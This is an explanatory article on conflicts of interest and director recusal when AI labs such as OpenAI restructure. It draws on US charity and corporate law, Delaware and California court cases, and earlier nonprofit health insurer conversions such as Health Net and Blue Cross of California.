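# Recusal by directors with financial interests when AI labs restructure

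## What recusal is and why AI lab restructurings call for it

Recusal is a director's withdrawal from a decision because of a conflict of interest. Directors, the members of an organisation's board, owe the organisation loyalty when they decide on its behalf. An interested director stands to gain or lose personally from a decision in a way the organisation does not. A disinterested director has no material stake in the decision and no material tie to anyone who does.

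A version of this problem arises at AI labs when a charity controls a company whose investors have accepted a limit on their profits, with anything above the limit going to the charity. Suppose the charity's board votes on removing the limit, and some directors own shares in the company that may be worth far more without it. Removing the limit could still be right for the charity, since a company that can promise larger returns can raise more money. But those directors would gain even if it were wrong for the charity, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether they voted for the charity's benefit or their own. OpenAI removed a limit of this kind in October 2025, and most of what the public knows about recusal at AI labs comes from its history.

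### From disclosure to resignation

Saying that a director "recused herself" can mean anything from abstaining from the vote to being excluded from the work for months. The mildest step is to disclose the interest. The director still takes part fully, but her colleagues can discount her advice. The IRS, the US tax agency, prints a sample conflict-of-interest policy in its instructions for organisations applying for charitable status, though charities need not adopt it. Under the sample, a director with a financial interest discloses it and then leaves while the others decide whether it is a conflict, so she does not judge her own case.

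Directors need to know the details of a colleague's financial interest, not just that it exists. The chief executive of Towers Watson, who was also a director, negotiated its $18 billion merger with Willis. During the price negotiations, he received an offer of about $140 million in pay for the three years after the deal, compared with roughly $24 million under his existing terms. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Recent Delaware Cases on Managing Conflicts* (2020), the Delaware Supreme Court found that the disinterested directors had not known about the offer, even if he had kept them generally informed about the talks.

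Abstaining, which means not voting, is easy to do and verify, but it may change very little. Four of the 12 directors of NCI Building Systems had ties to a large stockholder that also held a stake in the company NCI was merging with, and all four abstained from the final vote. In a stockholder lawsuit over the merger, the judge called their abstentions "cookie-cutter". According to the stockholders who sued, the four had already joined the discussion in which the board chose to pursue the merger, met the financial adviser to the committee that was meant to examine the deal independently, and argued for terms that favoured the large stockholder.

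A director can go further and leave the room. In an exchange on openparliament.ca, a questioner on a Canadian parliamentary committee explained that someone who stays may sway the other votes without casting one. The IRS sample requires the interested director to be absent for both the discussion and the vote, though she may make a presentation first. That allowance is a weak point, because a charity that followed the sample exactly could end up with much the same sequence of events as in a 2020 Delaware case. The case concerned an offer through which Coty's largest stockholder raised its holding from 40% to 60%. As Jenkins (2020) points out in *Conflicts of Interest*, the company's disclosure to stockholders indicated that directors with ties to that stockholder attended the key meeting, spoke in support of the deal and left before the vote. The judge refused to dismiss the claims against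 them at that stage.

A director who misses the whole meeting may still have shaped the terms being discussed, so a fuller recusal also covers the negotiations. When a buyer approached Intersections, the company's managers suggested a price range that the board might accept. The board formed an independent committee only afterwards. The final price in the $90 million deal was just below the middle of the managers' range. Recusal from negotiations works only if the director withdraws before anyone discusses price.

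Withholding information from a director is stricter still, and a board cannot always do it. A witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee how one board handled conflicts, according to openparliament.ca. Members received a memo listing the projects up for review and replied with their conflicts. Those with a conflict got no papers on that project and left the meeting while the others dealt with it.

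Delaware, where many American companies have their legal home, starts from the opposite presumption: directors have broad rights to see company information. National Law Review lists three exceptions:

- an agreement to the contrary;
- privileged communications between a committee that excludes the director and that committee's lawyers;
- a conflict so plain that the director could no longer reasonably expect the board's lawyers to be acting for her too.

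The third exception may not apply until late in the process. According to the 2013 opinion from the Delaware Courts, Kalisman was a director of the company Morgans and a founding member of the investment firm that was its largest stockholder, with about 13.9% of the shares. He also sat on the committee the board had set up to weigh the company's options. McLaughlin and McGovern (2019) explain that the board could withhold privileged advice from him about a plan to rearrange the company's capital only after the committee and the board had met to vote on the plan. The board gets a much cleaner separation when a director agrees in advance not to see such papers than when it has to withhold them against the director's wishes.

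The last step is to resign. The law firm Perkins Coie discusses an agreement to resign as a way to keep a director from having to choose between neglecting her duties and asking for information she should not have. The board then loses her judgment on everything else, so resignation makes most sense where the conflict touches most of the job. A conflict almost that broad arose in 2026, though it was in a new director's government job rather than on the board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher with a post at the US government's centre for AI standards, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI. The foundation's announcement noted that in his government role he would recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations, although evaluating advanced models had been a large part of his work there.

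### Three kinds of interest

The most obvious financial interest is equity in the lab, such as shares, options, or a right to part of the profits. The IRS sample policy also counts a *potential* ownership interest in an entity with which the charity is negotiating, so a chief executive who owns nothing today but may receive shares once a restructuring closes could have a financial interest. The sample policy leaves the other directors to decide whether a financial interest is a conflict. Some holdings are harder to classify. When OpenAI (2019) announced its first for-profit arm, it named the charitable foundation of Reid Hoffman, one of its directors, among the investors. Any gains would go to the foundation rather than to Hoffman himself, but he had a reason to care about them that his colleagues lacked.

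A director may also own or run an outside firm that deals with the lab as a customer, supplier or source of finance. Even without shares in the lab, such a director can have a strong interest in its prices, contracts and growth. In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed the heads of two financial companies, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to its own board and the operating company's board. The announcement describes no dealings between either firm and OpenAI. But if a bank did buy OpenAI's models or earn fees from its fundraising, its chief executive would have an interest that OpenAI would not discover by asking only about shareholdings.

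The remaining kind of financial interest comes through a family member or a competitor. A spouse's shares enrich the household just as the director's own would, which is why the IRS sample policy covers interests held through family. A tie to a competitor can give a director a reason to want the restructuring to fail. Elon Musk left the board of the OpenAI nonprofit in February 2018, about five years before he founded the competing lab xAI. If he had still been a director in 2023, he would have had a personal reason to vote against anything that made it easier for OpenAI to raise money.

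These interests need different remedies. A director can sell shares, but she cannot readily sell a company she founded, and selling assets does not remove a conflict that arises from a sibling. For many interests outside the lab, recusal or resignation is the only practical remedy.

### OpenAI's three forms and the profit cap

OpenAI has changed its legal form twice. The nonprofit has kept formal control throughout, but ownership of the returns has changed greatly.

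| Period | Form | Who owned it | Who controlled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019 | OpenAI nonprofit, a charity | Nobody: a charity has no shareholders | Its own board |
| 2019–2025 | Capped-profit company, under the nonprofit | Investors and employees held interests with limited returns; the nonprofit owned everything above the limits | The nonprofit's board |
| Since October 2025 | OpenAI Group, under the nonprofit (now the OpenAI Foundation) | At closing: the Foundation 26%, Microsoft roughly 27%, current and former employees and other investors 47% | The Foundation, which appoints the directors and can replace them |

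OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, owns part of it. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation also received a warrant, a right to further shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. When the new structure began, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on OpenAI Group's board.

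In the middle period, a profit cap limited each investor's returns to a multiple of the sum invested. For the first round of investors, the cap was 100 times, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Anything above that belonged to the nonprofit.

If an investor put in *I* under a cap of *k* times, and the stake would have returned *V* with no cap, the investor received the smaller of *V* and *kI*, and the nonprofit received any excess of *V* over *kI*. For the $10 million investor in the earlier example, the cap made no difference if the stake would have returned $600 million. If it would have returned $3 billion, the investor kept $1 billion and the nonprofit collected $2 billion. Removing the cap with nothing given in exchange would give the investor that $2 billion as well.

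So the nonprofit held something close to a bet on extraordinary success, which could be worth an enormous sum if OpenAI achieved what it was aiming for but would otherwise be worth nothing. In 2019 the company wrote that if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe its investors and staff. Such an asset is very hard to price because its value depends almost entirely on how likely one thinks the extreme outcomes are.

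The caps also differed between holders. OpenAI negotiated them in advance with each limited partner (its term for the investors and employees who held stakes) and expected to set lower multiples in later rounds. Two directors with stakes of the same size could therefore gain different amounts from the removal of the caps, so the amounts they had invested would not be enough alone to determine who was more conflicted.

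### Why a restructuring is harder than a purchase

Conflict-of-interest policies are written for simpler transactions, such as a charity renting a building from one of its directors. That director leaves the room while the others look at what else is available. Under the IRS sample policy, the board considers whether the charity could, with reasonable effort, get better terms from someone whose involvement creates no conflict. In a restructuring, the nonprofit has no such alternative because it can only bargain with the people who already hold stakes in its company, and some of them may be its own directors and managers.

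A restructuring also revalues every stake at once. OpenAI's capped interests were converted in October 2025, and all shareholders now hold regular equity, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Someone had to decide what fraction of the company the nonprofit should get for giving up its claim above the caps, and each extra percentage point for the nonprofit had to come from the other holders.

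Each percentage point of OpenAI is worth billions of dollars. OpenAI valued the Foundation's 26% at about $130 billion, which implies $500 billion for the whole company and $5 billion a point. By November 2026, the company's reported valuation was $1.25 trillion, or $12.5 billion a point (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Someone also had to value the warrant. The Foundation's tax filing shows rights to about $26.8 billion in shares at the end of 2025, on top of $140.2 billion in equity, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes the filing obtained by the New York Times.

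The parts of a restructuring depend on one another, so a director cannot easily recuse from just one. At Charter Communications, an American cable company, four of the ten directors had ties to its largest stockholder, Liberty Broadband. They voted for two acquisitions but recused themselves from the final vote on issuing shares to Liberty. The acquisitions could not go ahead without the share issue, and the court found that by approving the acquisitions, the four directors had helped to secure the share issue. A lab director is in a similar position if they sit out the vote on the size of the nonprofit's stake but vote for a new structure that requires the nonprofit to have one.

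Managers usually draw up the restructuring plan, since they know the accounts, talk to the investors and instruct the lawyers. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who signed the 2019 announcement of OpenAI's capped-profit company, were both executives of that company and directors of the nonprofit that controlled it. They and the chief executive, Sam Altman, were the three employees on the nonprofit's eight-member board. OpenAI's *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission*, the company's case for a second restructuring, proposed giving the nonprofit shares at a valuation set by independent financial advisers. Independent advice on price is a real protection, but it does less to safeguard the earlier choice of which plans to put before the advisers. A director who helped make that choice has influenced the result well before any vote.

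The objection to strict recusal is that it can leave the decision to the people who understand it least. Lawyers writing for CLS Blue Sky Blog acknowledge that directors who know a deal best bring real benefits, and that their knowledge often comes from the same place as their conflict. This problem is probably worse at an AI lab than at most companies. The value of the nonprofit's claim above the caps depends on what the technology will be able to do, and the people best placed to judge that mostly work at the lab and may well be paid in its equity.

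The objection is a good reason to let interested directors answer questions, but a much weaker reason to let them deliberate or negotiate, since the remaining directors can hire their own experts. The remaining directors have to do that hiring themselves, however. In the NCI merger, the independent committee relied on management to vet and hire its financial adviser, and the judge counted that as one sign that the process was controlled.

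Recusal depends on having enough disinterested directors left to make the decision. OpenAI's 2019 voting rule kept directors with financial stakes out of votes where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. OpenAI also allowed only a minority of the board to hold such stakes at any one time, which left a majority without them.

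## What the law asks of directors with a financial interest

The applicable rules determine how many disinterested directors a decision needs and what conflicted directors may do in the meantime. An American charity can be subject at once to the law of the state where it incorporated, federal tax law and its own conflict policy. None of these bans deals between a charity and its directors outright. They differ mainly in how far they leave the judgment to disinterested directors.

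### Disclosure and abstention at Sibley Hospital

Until the early 1970s, Sibley Memorial Hospital, a charity in Washington, D.C., kept much of its spare cash at banks and savings institutions where its trustees (its directors) held positions of responsibility. One checking account, which paid no interest, usually held more than $250,000 and once nearly $1 million. A group of patients sued, accusing the trustees of conspiring to enrich those institutions.

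In *Stern v. Lucy Webb Hayes National Training School for Deaconesses & Missionaries*, Judge Gesell (1974) found no conspiracy, but ruled that every hospital trustee still on trial had failed in the duty to supervise. The hospital's treasurer had made nearly all the investment decisions himself, and the two committees that should have supervised him did not meet for over ten years. The judge also found that all of these trustees had at some point approved dealings with their own institutions.

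Gesell set out two duties for trustees with conflicts of interest. A trustee who knows that the hospital is about to deal with a firm in which he has a substantial interest or a senior post must disclose this to the people who will approve the deal, along with any reason they may not know of why the deal could be bad for the hospital. He must also abstain from voting and take no active part in the decision.

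Directors must therefore disclose more than the interest itself. A banker on the board who knows that another bank pays a better rate has to say so, and the patients had shown that some trustees kept quiet about better terms elsewhere.

Most of the votes cast by trustees with conflicts of interest had made no difference. One trustee, for example, joined a dozen disinterested colleagues in a unanimous decision to open a bank account. But George Ferris, the chairman and main owner of an investment firm, urged the hospital's small investment committee to recommend hiring his firm, and he may also have voted for the recommendation. Even the patients accepted that the firm's fee was fair, but the judge still held Ferris's participation against him because his advice and vote may have been crucial.

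The hospital had meanwhile adopted its own by-law, which barred a conflicted trustee from voting, using personal influence or counting toward the quorum (the minimum attendance for a valid meeting). The trustee could still briefly state his position and answer questions.

The judge did not remove any trustees or award damages, partly because the defendants were a small minority of the board and had not profited personally. He ordered the hospital to adopt a written investment policy and, for five years, to give trustees a statement before each board meeting listing its business with their institutions. He also advised the hospital to choose trustees whose institutions did no substantial business with it, which would make recusal unnecessary.

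### A Delaware charity with no disinterested directors

*Stern* was a trial court's ruling on hospitals in the District of Columbia. Delaware's Supreme Court cited it 17 years later in a case much closer to an AI lab's restructuring. In that case, a charity had swapped its largest asset with a company in which the charity's directors held shares.

The F.M. Kirby Foundation owned 15% of Alleghany Corporation in 1985, and those shares made up 80% of the foundation's assets. Because the foundation's directors also held large blocks of Alleghany stock, federal tax law required the foundation to cut its stake to 2% by 1986 or pay a penalty tax. Alleghany proposed to take back the shares in exchange for American Express shares it held. Under a tax rule then in force, the swap would save Alleghany about $26 million.

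All four of the foundation's directors were siblings who owned Alleghany stock. Fred Kirby chaired Alleghany and was president of the foundation's board, and his brother Allan sat on both boards. The foundation's longtime lawyer negotiated for it, with authority to get the best price he could from Alleghany but not to look for another buyer. Alleghany's bankers wanted a discount because the foundation had to sell, while the lawyer wanted a premium because of the tax saving. They settled on market prices, and the foundation exchanged 1,118,826 Alleghany shares, worth roughly $86 million, for 2,062,940 American Express shares.

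The siblings later fell out over seats on the board and went to court. Delaware's attorney general joined the case to challenge the swap and asked the court to apply the law of trusts, which virtually prohibits a trustee from dealing with himself. In *Oberly v. Kirby*, Walsh (1991) wrote for the court and applied the more flexible law of corporations, because the founder had chosen to set up a corporation.

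The court found that none of the four siblings was disinterested. Some of them had argued that there was no real conflict because Fred and Allan had stayed away from the Alleghany board meeting that approved the swap, and the two sisters merely owned shares. The court rejected the first argument because the brothers, after recusing themselves at the company, had voted at the charity, where they could favour the company at the charity's expense. It rejected the second because the sisters' shares gave them a motive to do the same.

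The ruling is directly relevant to AI labs whose directors sit on both a charity's board and its company's board. Recusal at the company protects the company's investors, but to protect the charity, a director has to withdraw from the charity's decision.

Because nobody was left to approve the swap independently, the court had to judge it under entire fairness, Delaware's strictest test of a conflicted transaction. The interested directors must prove that they dealt fairly and that the price was fair. (A Delaware court later applied the same test to Tesla's purchase of SolarCity.) The swap passed the test. On fair dealing, Walsh gave weight to more than a month of hard bargaining, in which the foundation's lawyer got Alleghany to drop its demand for a discount.

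The court judged the swap's price against what the foundation could have got elsewhere. Selling on the open market would have incurred registration costs and lowered the share price. A private buyer would have wanted a discount because it could not have resold the shares for two years. The court found the market price fair because it was better than either alternative. The attorney general argued that the foundation deserved part of the $26 million tax saving, but the court held that the relevant value was that of the shares "in the Foundation's hands, not in Alleghany's hands." It also found that the foundation had not needed to hire an investment bank to assess the price.

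This price test could disadvantage a charity that gives up its claim to an AI company's profits above a cap. Removing the cap may make the company worth more, but if a court followed *Oberly* closely, the charity would have no right to a share of that gain. The deal would only have to leave the charity better off than its next best alternative would.

The Kirby Foundation's alternatives were poor because the tax deadline forced it to sell. A lab's charity without such a deadline could keep its claim, so a fair price would have to exceed the claim's value. The court in *Oberly* had market prices for both stocks, but nobody trades claims to profits above a cap.

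The court also said that if some directors had been disinterested, a committee of independent directors could have approved the swap, and the attorney general would then have had to prove that something was wrong with it. Walsh added in a footnote that a court would still examine such an approval more closely for a charity than for a business, though he did not say how much more closely. He also wrote that any approval that clearly threatened the charity's purpose or assets would not bind the court.

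### Federal tax law and the IRS sample policy

Section 4958 of the federal tax code penalises insiders who take more out of a charity than they put in. According to the IRS's *Treasury Decision 8978* (2002), it covers people in a position to exercise substantial influence over a public charity or a social welfare organisation. The law does not require anyone to recuse, but it rewards charities whose conflicted directors do. If a charity takes three steps before it pays an insider or transfers property to one, the IRS must presume that the pay was reasonable or the price fair. The steps appear in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019):

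1. A board or committee made up entirely of people without a conflict approves the terms in advance.
2. That body obtains and relies on suitable comparisons, such as independent appraisals or competing offers.
3. It records the basis for its decision at the time, which means by its next meeting or within 60 days of its final action, whichever is later.

A conflicted director may meet the others to answer questions, but must be absent while they debate and vote. If she stays for the debate, she becomes part of the approving body, which then includes someone with a conflict.

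The regulation also defines conflict more broadly than ownership. It excludes from the approving body insiders who benefit from the deal, their relatives, and anyone who works under such an insider or whose pay the insider approves. It also bars two directors from approving each other's deals. If an AI lab's chief executive were due to receive shares, an executive who reported to the chief executive could not sit on the approving body, even if that executive would receive nothing.

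The records must name the members who were present for the debate and those who voted, and describe anything a conflicted member did. A charity that wants the presumption must therefore record who recused, but the regulation does not require it to publish that record.

Once the presumption applies, the IRS can rebut it only with evidence that outweighs the charity's comparisons. This makes the second step the difficult one in a restructuring. A board setting a hospital director's salary can survey other hospitals, but one pricing a claim to profits above a cap would have little to compare it with. Skipping the steps does not itself break a rule, and the regulation bars the IRS from inferring from the omission that the deal was a bad one.

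The penalties fall mostly on the person who gained. The IRS's *Intermediate sanctions* puts the first tax at 25% of the excess benefit, with a further 200% if the insider does not correct the deal in time. Suppose a director gets shares worth $50 million from a charity in return for something worth $30 million. She owes $5 million on the $20 million excess, and another $40 million if she does not correct the deal in time.

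Directors and other managers who knowingly and wilfully approve such a deal face a tax of 10%. That would be $2 million here, but the law caps it at $20,000 for any one transaction, so section 4958 poses little financial risk to them. A director who properly opposes the deal owes nothing, and one who relies on the three steps or on a professional's reasoned written opinion does not count as having acted knowingly. The IRS may also propose revoking the charity's tax exemption, according to its *Excise tax on excess benefit transactions*, but that would punish the charity along with its insiders.

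The IRS sample conflict policy sets out a similar procedure. Once the interested director has left the meeting, the chair may appoint a disinterested person or committee to look for alternatives. If they find nothing better, a majority of the disinterested directors decides whether the deal is fair and in the charity's interest. The minutes must name those present and record the alternatives they discussed. Each year, directors also sign a statement that they have read the policy and agreed to follow it.

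### California's stricter count

Section 5233 of California's corporations code asks for more than approval by disinterested directors. It applies when a charity makes a deal in which a director has a material financial interest. In the 2009 text of the California Corporations Code's *Standards Of Conduct* (2009), the interested director escapes liability if all of the following are true:

- the charity made the deal for its own benefit;
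- the terms were fair and reasonable to the charity at the time;
- the board knew the material facts and approved the deal in advance, by a majority of all directors in office, without counting the interested directors' votes;
- the charity could not have got a better deal with reasonable effort, or the board reasonably investigated and concluded in good faith that it could not.

A committee's approval is enough only if it was not reasonably practicable to get the board's approval first, and the board then ratifies the deal at its next meeting. Approval by the attorney general, or by a court in a case that includes the attorney general, also protects the director, whether it comes before or after the deal closes. If the deal fails these tests, a court can order the director to hand over her profits, return property or pay damages, with extra damages for fraud.

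Interested directors may count toward the quorum, and section 5233 of the California Corporations Code does not require them to leave the room. But if the board makes an improper distribution or an improper loan to a director, the same article treats any director who was present and abstained as having approved it.

Section 5233 governs charities incorporated in California. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, so Delaware's rules on conflicts of interest apply to its directors. However, the attorneys general of both California and Delaware set conditions for its 2025 restructuring.

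### Delaware before and after March 2025

Delaware's legislature wrote its main rule on interested directors, section 144 of the corporation law, in 1967. The law firm Goodwin's *Delaware Creates More Corporate Clarity* (2025) explains that the older version stopped courts from voiding a deal solely because an interested director had attended the meeting or voted. It left courts to set the standard for judging the director's conduct. If disinterested directors had approved the deal, judges generally deferred to them under the business judgment rule. Otherwise, the directors could have to prove entire fairness.

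On March 25, 2025, the governor signed an amendment that greatly strengthened the protection section 144 gives directors. A deal that meets the section's conditions can no longer lead to damages or a court order against a director because of the conflict. Under the current text of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a deal between a company and its directors, or a firm in which they have an interest, can qualify if disinterested directors approve it, if disinterested stockholders approve it in an informed and uncoerced vote, or if it is fair. H2O, a collection of open legal casebooks, describes the two kinds of approval as ways to avoid entire fairness review.

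For the directors' route, everyone on the board or committee must know the material facts about the interest and the deal. A majority of the disinterested directors then serving must approve the deal in good faith and without gross negligence. Their votes count even if they are too few to make a quorum. If most of the board is interested, a committee of at least two directors must approve or recommend the deal, and the board must have determined that each committee member is disinterested.

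This route does not require recusal. An interested director may start the deal, negotiate it, sit through the meeting and vote, and the deal still qualifies if enough disinterested directors approve it knowing the required facts, including her involvement. Delaware therefore now relies on disclosure, while *Stern* and the federal regulation rely on recusal.

The legislature set tougher conditions for deals with a controlling stockholder. The committee must have the power to negotiate and reject such a deal, unless the deal qualifies because disinterested stockholders voted for it or because it is fair. Taking a company private can require approval by both the committee and the stockholders. These conditions protect a company's smaller investors from whoever controls it. If a charity controls an AI company, they would protect the investors from the charity, but they would not protect the charity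 if its own directors gave too much away.

The amendment also applies to some earlier deals, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Delaware Law Alert* (2025). OpenAI did not need this retroactive coverage because it exchanged its capped interests for ordinary shares seven months after the amendment was signed.

It is less clear how far section 144 covers a charity such as OpenAI's nonprofit. In 1991, Walsh held that it did not apply directly to charities, because it dealt with stockholders' rights and charities have no stockholders. He applied "similar" standards instead. In 2010 Delaware added section 114, which applies most of the corporation law to corporations without stock. Rohrbacher (2020), in *The 2010 Nonstock Amendments to Delaware's General Corporation Law*, calls it a "translator", and Zeberkiewicz (2020) explains that it replaces "stockholder" with "member" and exempts a list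 of provisions. The Delaware Code's *Application of chapter to nonstock corporations* (2026) keeps that design, so section 144 covers charities unless one of the exemptions removes it.

Even if the 2025 amendment applies to charities, it suits them poorly. A vote of disinterested members offers little protection if a charity's members are its directors or their relatives, as at the Kirby Foundation. The amendment protects directors from court orders and damages but doesn't mention suits brought by an attorney general for the public. A director of a Delaware charity could argue that approval by her disinterested colleagues now ends the matter. The attorney general could reply that *Oberly* still requires closer review when charitable assets are at stake. The attorney general's argument seems stronger, because the court based that closer review on the directors' special duty to the charitable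 purpose, which the amendment did not remove.

### Who can take directors to court

Stockholders can sue when directors cheat a business, but a charity has no stockholders. The people it exists to help are often the general public, so nobody can identify them all or ask for their consent. Delaware law makes the attorney general responsible for protecting them. Walsh went further and reasoned that an attorney general who does not challenge a deal effectively ratifies it on their behalf.

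The attorney general in *Oberly* objected that this left the public to depend on "the inclination and budget of a public official". The court answered that even a complete ban on conflicted deals would depend on the same official to enforce it. That is true, but a ban is much cheaper to enforce. Under a ban, the attorney general only has to show that a director had an interest, while a fairness case means arguing about valuations against well-funded opponents. In *Oberly* he also joined a lawsuit that had already begun because of a dispute within the Kirby family, without which the swap might never have come before a judge.

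Other jurisdictions let slightly more people sue. A federal court allowed the Sibley patients to sue as a class. In California, the charity, a director, an officer or a person authorised by the attorney general can also bring a claim under section 5233, as long as the attorney general is a party. *Turner v. Victoria* (Guerrero, 2023) confirms that a director may sue other directors for self-dealing. That gives a director who loses the vote some leverage, and she will often know more about the deal than any official.

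California also gives charities a reason to disclose self-dealing deals. Under a rule of the California Attorney General, a charity that files written notice of such a deal starts a two-year limit on lawsuits over it. If the charity files no notice, most plaintiffs have three years from the deal to sue, and the attorney general has ten.

### A board of nine

Suppose a charity with nine directors controls an AI company and plans to give up its claim to profits above a cap in return for shares. Two directors hold substantial equity in the company, and that equity would be worth more without the cap. A third runs a firm that supplies the company with computing power and would get a longer contract under the plan. The other six have no stake.

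| Rule | What the three may do | What approval takes |
|---|---|---|
| *Stern* | Disclose their interests and any drawbacks they know of, then stay out of the decision and the vote | No special count; the board's usual majority |
| *Oberly* | No detailed rule, but their votes cannot supply the independent approval | A committee of independent directors, or proof of entire fairness in court |
| Federal presumption | Answer questions, then leave before the debate and vote | No special count, but only the six may take part |
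| IRS sample policy | Make a presentation, then leave before the discussion and vote | Four of the six |
| California section 5233 | Attend and speak, but their votes do not count | Five of the six, with fair terms and no better deal reasonably available |
| Delaware section 144 since 2025, if it applies | Negotiate, attend, speak and vote, if the others know of their role | Four of the six |

California law requires five votes, a majority of all nine seats. Two disinterested directors could block the plan there by voting against it, while in Delaware it would take three.

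Under Delaware's ordinary voting rules, it also matters whether the three interested directors leave the meeting. Unless the charity's own documents differ, five directors make a quorum, and a decision needs a majority of those present. The plan therefore needs four votes if the three leave, because six directors remain, but five if they stay and abstain, because all nine are present. In the second case, four votes in favour would satisfy section 144 but would not pass the plan. If the three stayed and voted yes, the plan would pass, but partly on the votes of interested directors.

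Now suppose the supplier gets nothing from the plan, and the board decides that the supplier's chief executive is disinterested. Seven directors can then vote on the deal, and a majority is still four, but hers could be the fourth vote. A board's decision about who is disinterested can therefore determine whether a deal is approved.

The Delaware and California rules differ most if two more directors are promised shares, making five of the nine interested. Delaware's section 144 would then require a committee, which could have as few as two members, in which case both would have to agree. In California, the four remaining directors would fall short of the five votes needed, so the charity would have to go to the attorney general or a court. OpenAI's 2019 limit on how many directors could hold stakes guarded against this situation, but it would not have prevented a conflicted board if directors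 without stakes expected to receive them in the restructuring.

### Should disinterested approval be enough?

Delaware lawmakers have moved toward giving disinterested directors the final say on conflicted deals. According to H2O, the reasoning is that courts need not step in where informed people with no stake were free to refuse the deal. A conflicted deal can also be the best one on offer, as the Kirby swap probably was, and directors can judge that at the time with their own advisers. The final ruling on the swap came nearly six years after the foundation's board approved it, and unwinding an AI company's restructuring after that long would be close to impossible. If a judge will examine the price whatever the board does, the board also has less reason to keep its interested members out of the decision.

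One argument for keeping courts involved is that directors with no financial stake can still be a weak check. Sibley Hospital had plenty of disinterested trustees, but they routinely approved the treasurer's recommendations while as much as $1 million sat in an account that earned nothing. Under Delaware's statute, disinterested directors must act in good faith and without gross negligence, a standard that still permits a good deal of ordinary carelessness. Stockholders in a business who dislike the result can vote against the directors or sell their shares, but a charity's beneficiaries can do neither. If the disinterested directors fail them, only an official with many other cases is left to object.

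For charities, the second argument is more persuasive, but a court still might not catch every bad deal. In *Oberly*, the court upheld a deal that four interested directors had approved without seeking another buyer or an independent opinion on the price. That court could look up the market prices of both stocks. A judge valuing a claim to an AI company's profits above a cap would have no market price to consult, and would have to rely more on how the directors had bargained: who negotiated for the charity, what they knew, and whether they were free to say no.

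## How earlier nonprofit conversions handled insiders who stood to gain

Regulators had to judge this kind of bargaining from the 1980s to 2003, when many American nonprofit health insurers turned into for-profit companies or sold themselves to one. By 1993 about 25 companies had converted in California alone, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993). The nonprofit's value was supposed to pass to a charitable foundation. But the executives who planned the conversion often hoped to own shares in the new company or collect bonuses when the deal closed, so they could benefit from a low price that hurt the foundation.

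### Health Net

Health Net was California's second-largest health maintenance organisation (HMO), an insurer that arranges care through a set network of doctors and hospitals. In May 1991 news broke that its managers planned to convert it and buy it at the same time. State law required a converting HMO to give its fair market value to a charity, and Health Net put that value at $108 million. According to the Los Angeles Times' *State Says It Can't Help Bidders in HMO Takeover* (1991), Health Net itself would pay the charity $15 million up front and the rest over 15 years, nearly all of it from its own operations. The 32 managers would buy the company for $1.5 million.

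Nine of Health Net's 13 directors were on the buyout team. The board rejected two outside bids and all but rejected two others, including a $225 million offer from the hospital operator Humana. The Los Angeles Times did not report any recusals. If all nine had recused themselves, only four directors would have remained to vote, and the plan would have needed seven disinterested votes under California's section 5233.

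Two of the bidders asked the Department of Corporations, the state agency that approved conversions, for an independent review. An official replied that the agency could not tell the board which offers to consider. Another HMO, FHP, had earlier converted at a stated value of $38.6 million, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991), and a year later its managers held shares worth $114 million. The attorney general had backed a lawsuit to block that conversion, but the court ruled that the department had the final say and that FHP did not have to sell to the highest bidder, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Critics Oppose Health Net's For-Profit Plan*. Because of that ruling, the next attorney general stayed out of the Health Net case.

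The department could still refuse the deal, and the terms improved greatly before it agreed. In February 1992 the commissioner, Thomas Sayles, approved a version that gave a new foundation $300 million and 80% of the shares in Health Net's parent company. Those shares carried no votes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Health Net Is Still Enmeshed in Court Battles* (1993). The executives paid $1.5 million for the other 20% and complete voting control. Qual-Med, a rejected bidder, sued and said court documents showed that the commissioner's adviser, the investment bank Bear Stearns, had valued Health Net at $400 million and the managers' stake at $28 million. Sayles called the deal clearly fair.

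The Los Angeles Times' *Health Net Executives Sue for Stock Incentives* (1994) reported that by September 1994, after Health Net had merged with Qual-Med, the executives' shares were worth $140 million, about 93 times what they had paid less than three years earlier. The foundation presumably gained too, since it had received most of the equity. Taking shares as well as cash gave it some protection in case the commissioner had set the price too low.

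After the deal closed, the department ordered Health Net to rescind a further $65 million in stock awards to 29 executives or risk losing its permission to convert. Six executives, including the chairman, Roger Greaves, sued to get the awards back.

### Blue Cross of California

Blue Cross of California, a much larger nonprofit, moved most of its business into a new for-profit subsidiary called WellPoint in 1993. The public dispute that followed was about what the charity should receive and did not visibly involve recusal.

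State regulators first approved Blue Cross's transfer of business to WellPoint without requiring any payment to charity, according to Community Catalyst's *Conversion and Preservation of Charitable Assets*. Blue Cross then agreed to give $100 million over 20 years, which headed off a bill by Assemblyman Phillip Isenberg that would have forced it to contribute. WellPoint had already raised $517 million by selling 19.6% of its shares to the public, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). At that price, the 80.4% that Blue Cross kept was worth about $2.1 billion, more than 20 times what it had agreed to give.

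Gary Mendoza, by then the corporations commissioner, refused the $100 million. Governing's *Stinging the Blues* reports that he thought it was unrelated to the value Blue Cross had built up as a charity. At his urging, Blue Cross proposed a $2 billion foundation in September 1994. It eventually agreed to give all its assets, more than $3.2 billion, to two foundations. The regulator had required Blue Cross to dedicate its whole stake to charity before WellPoint's shareholders voted on the final merger in 1996.

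### CareFirst

WellPoint later began buying other nonprofit insurers. CareFirst ran nonprofit Blue Cross plans in Maryland, Delaware and Washington, D.C., and in November 2001 its board agreed to convert it and sell it to WellPoint for $1.3 billion. Maryland's insurance regulator, the Maryland Insurance Administration, took more than 100 hours of testimony and obtained over 85,000 pages of documents. Its 2003 report shows in unusual detail how insiders can influence a sale without voting on it.

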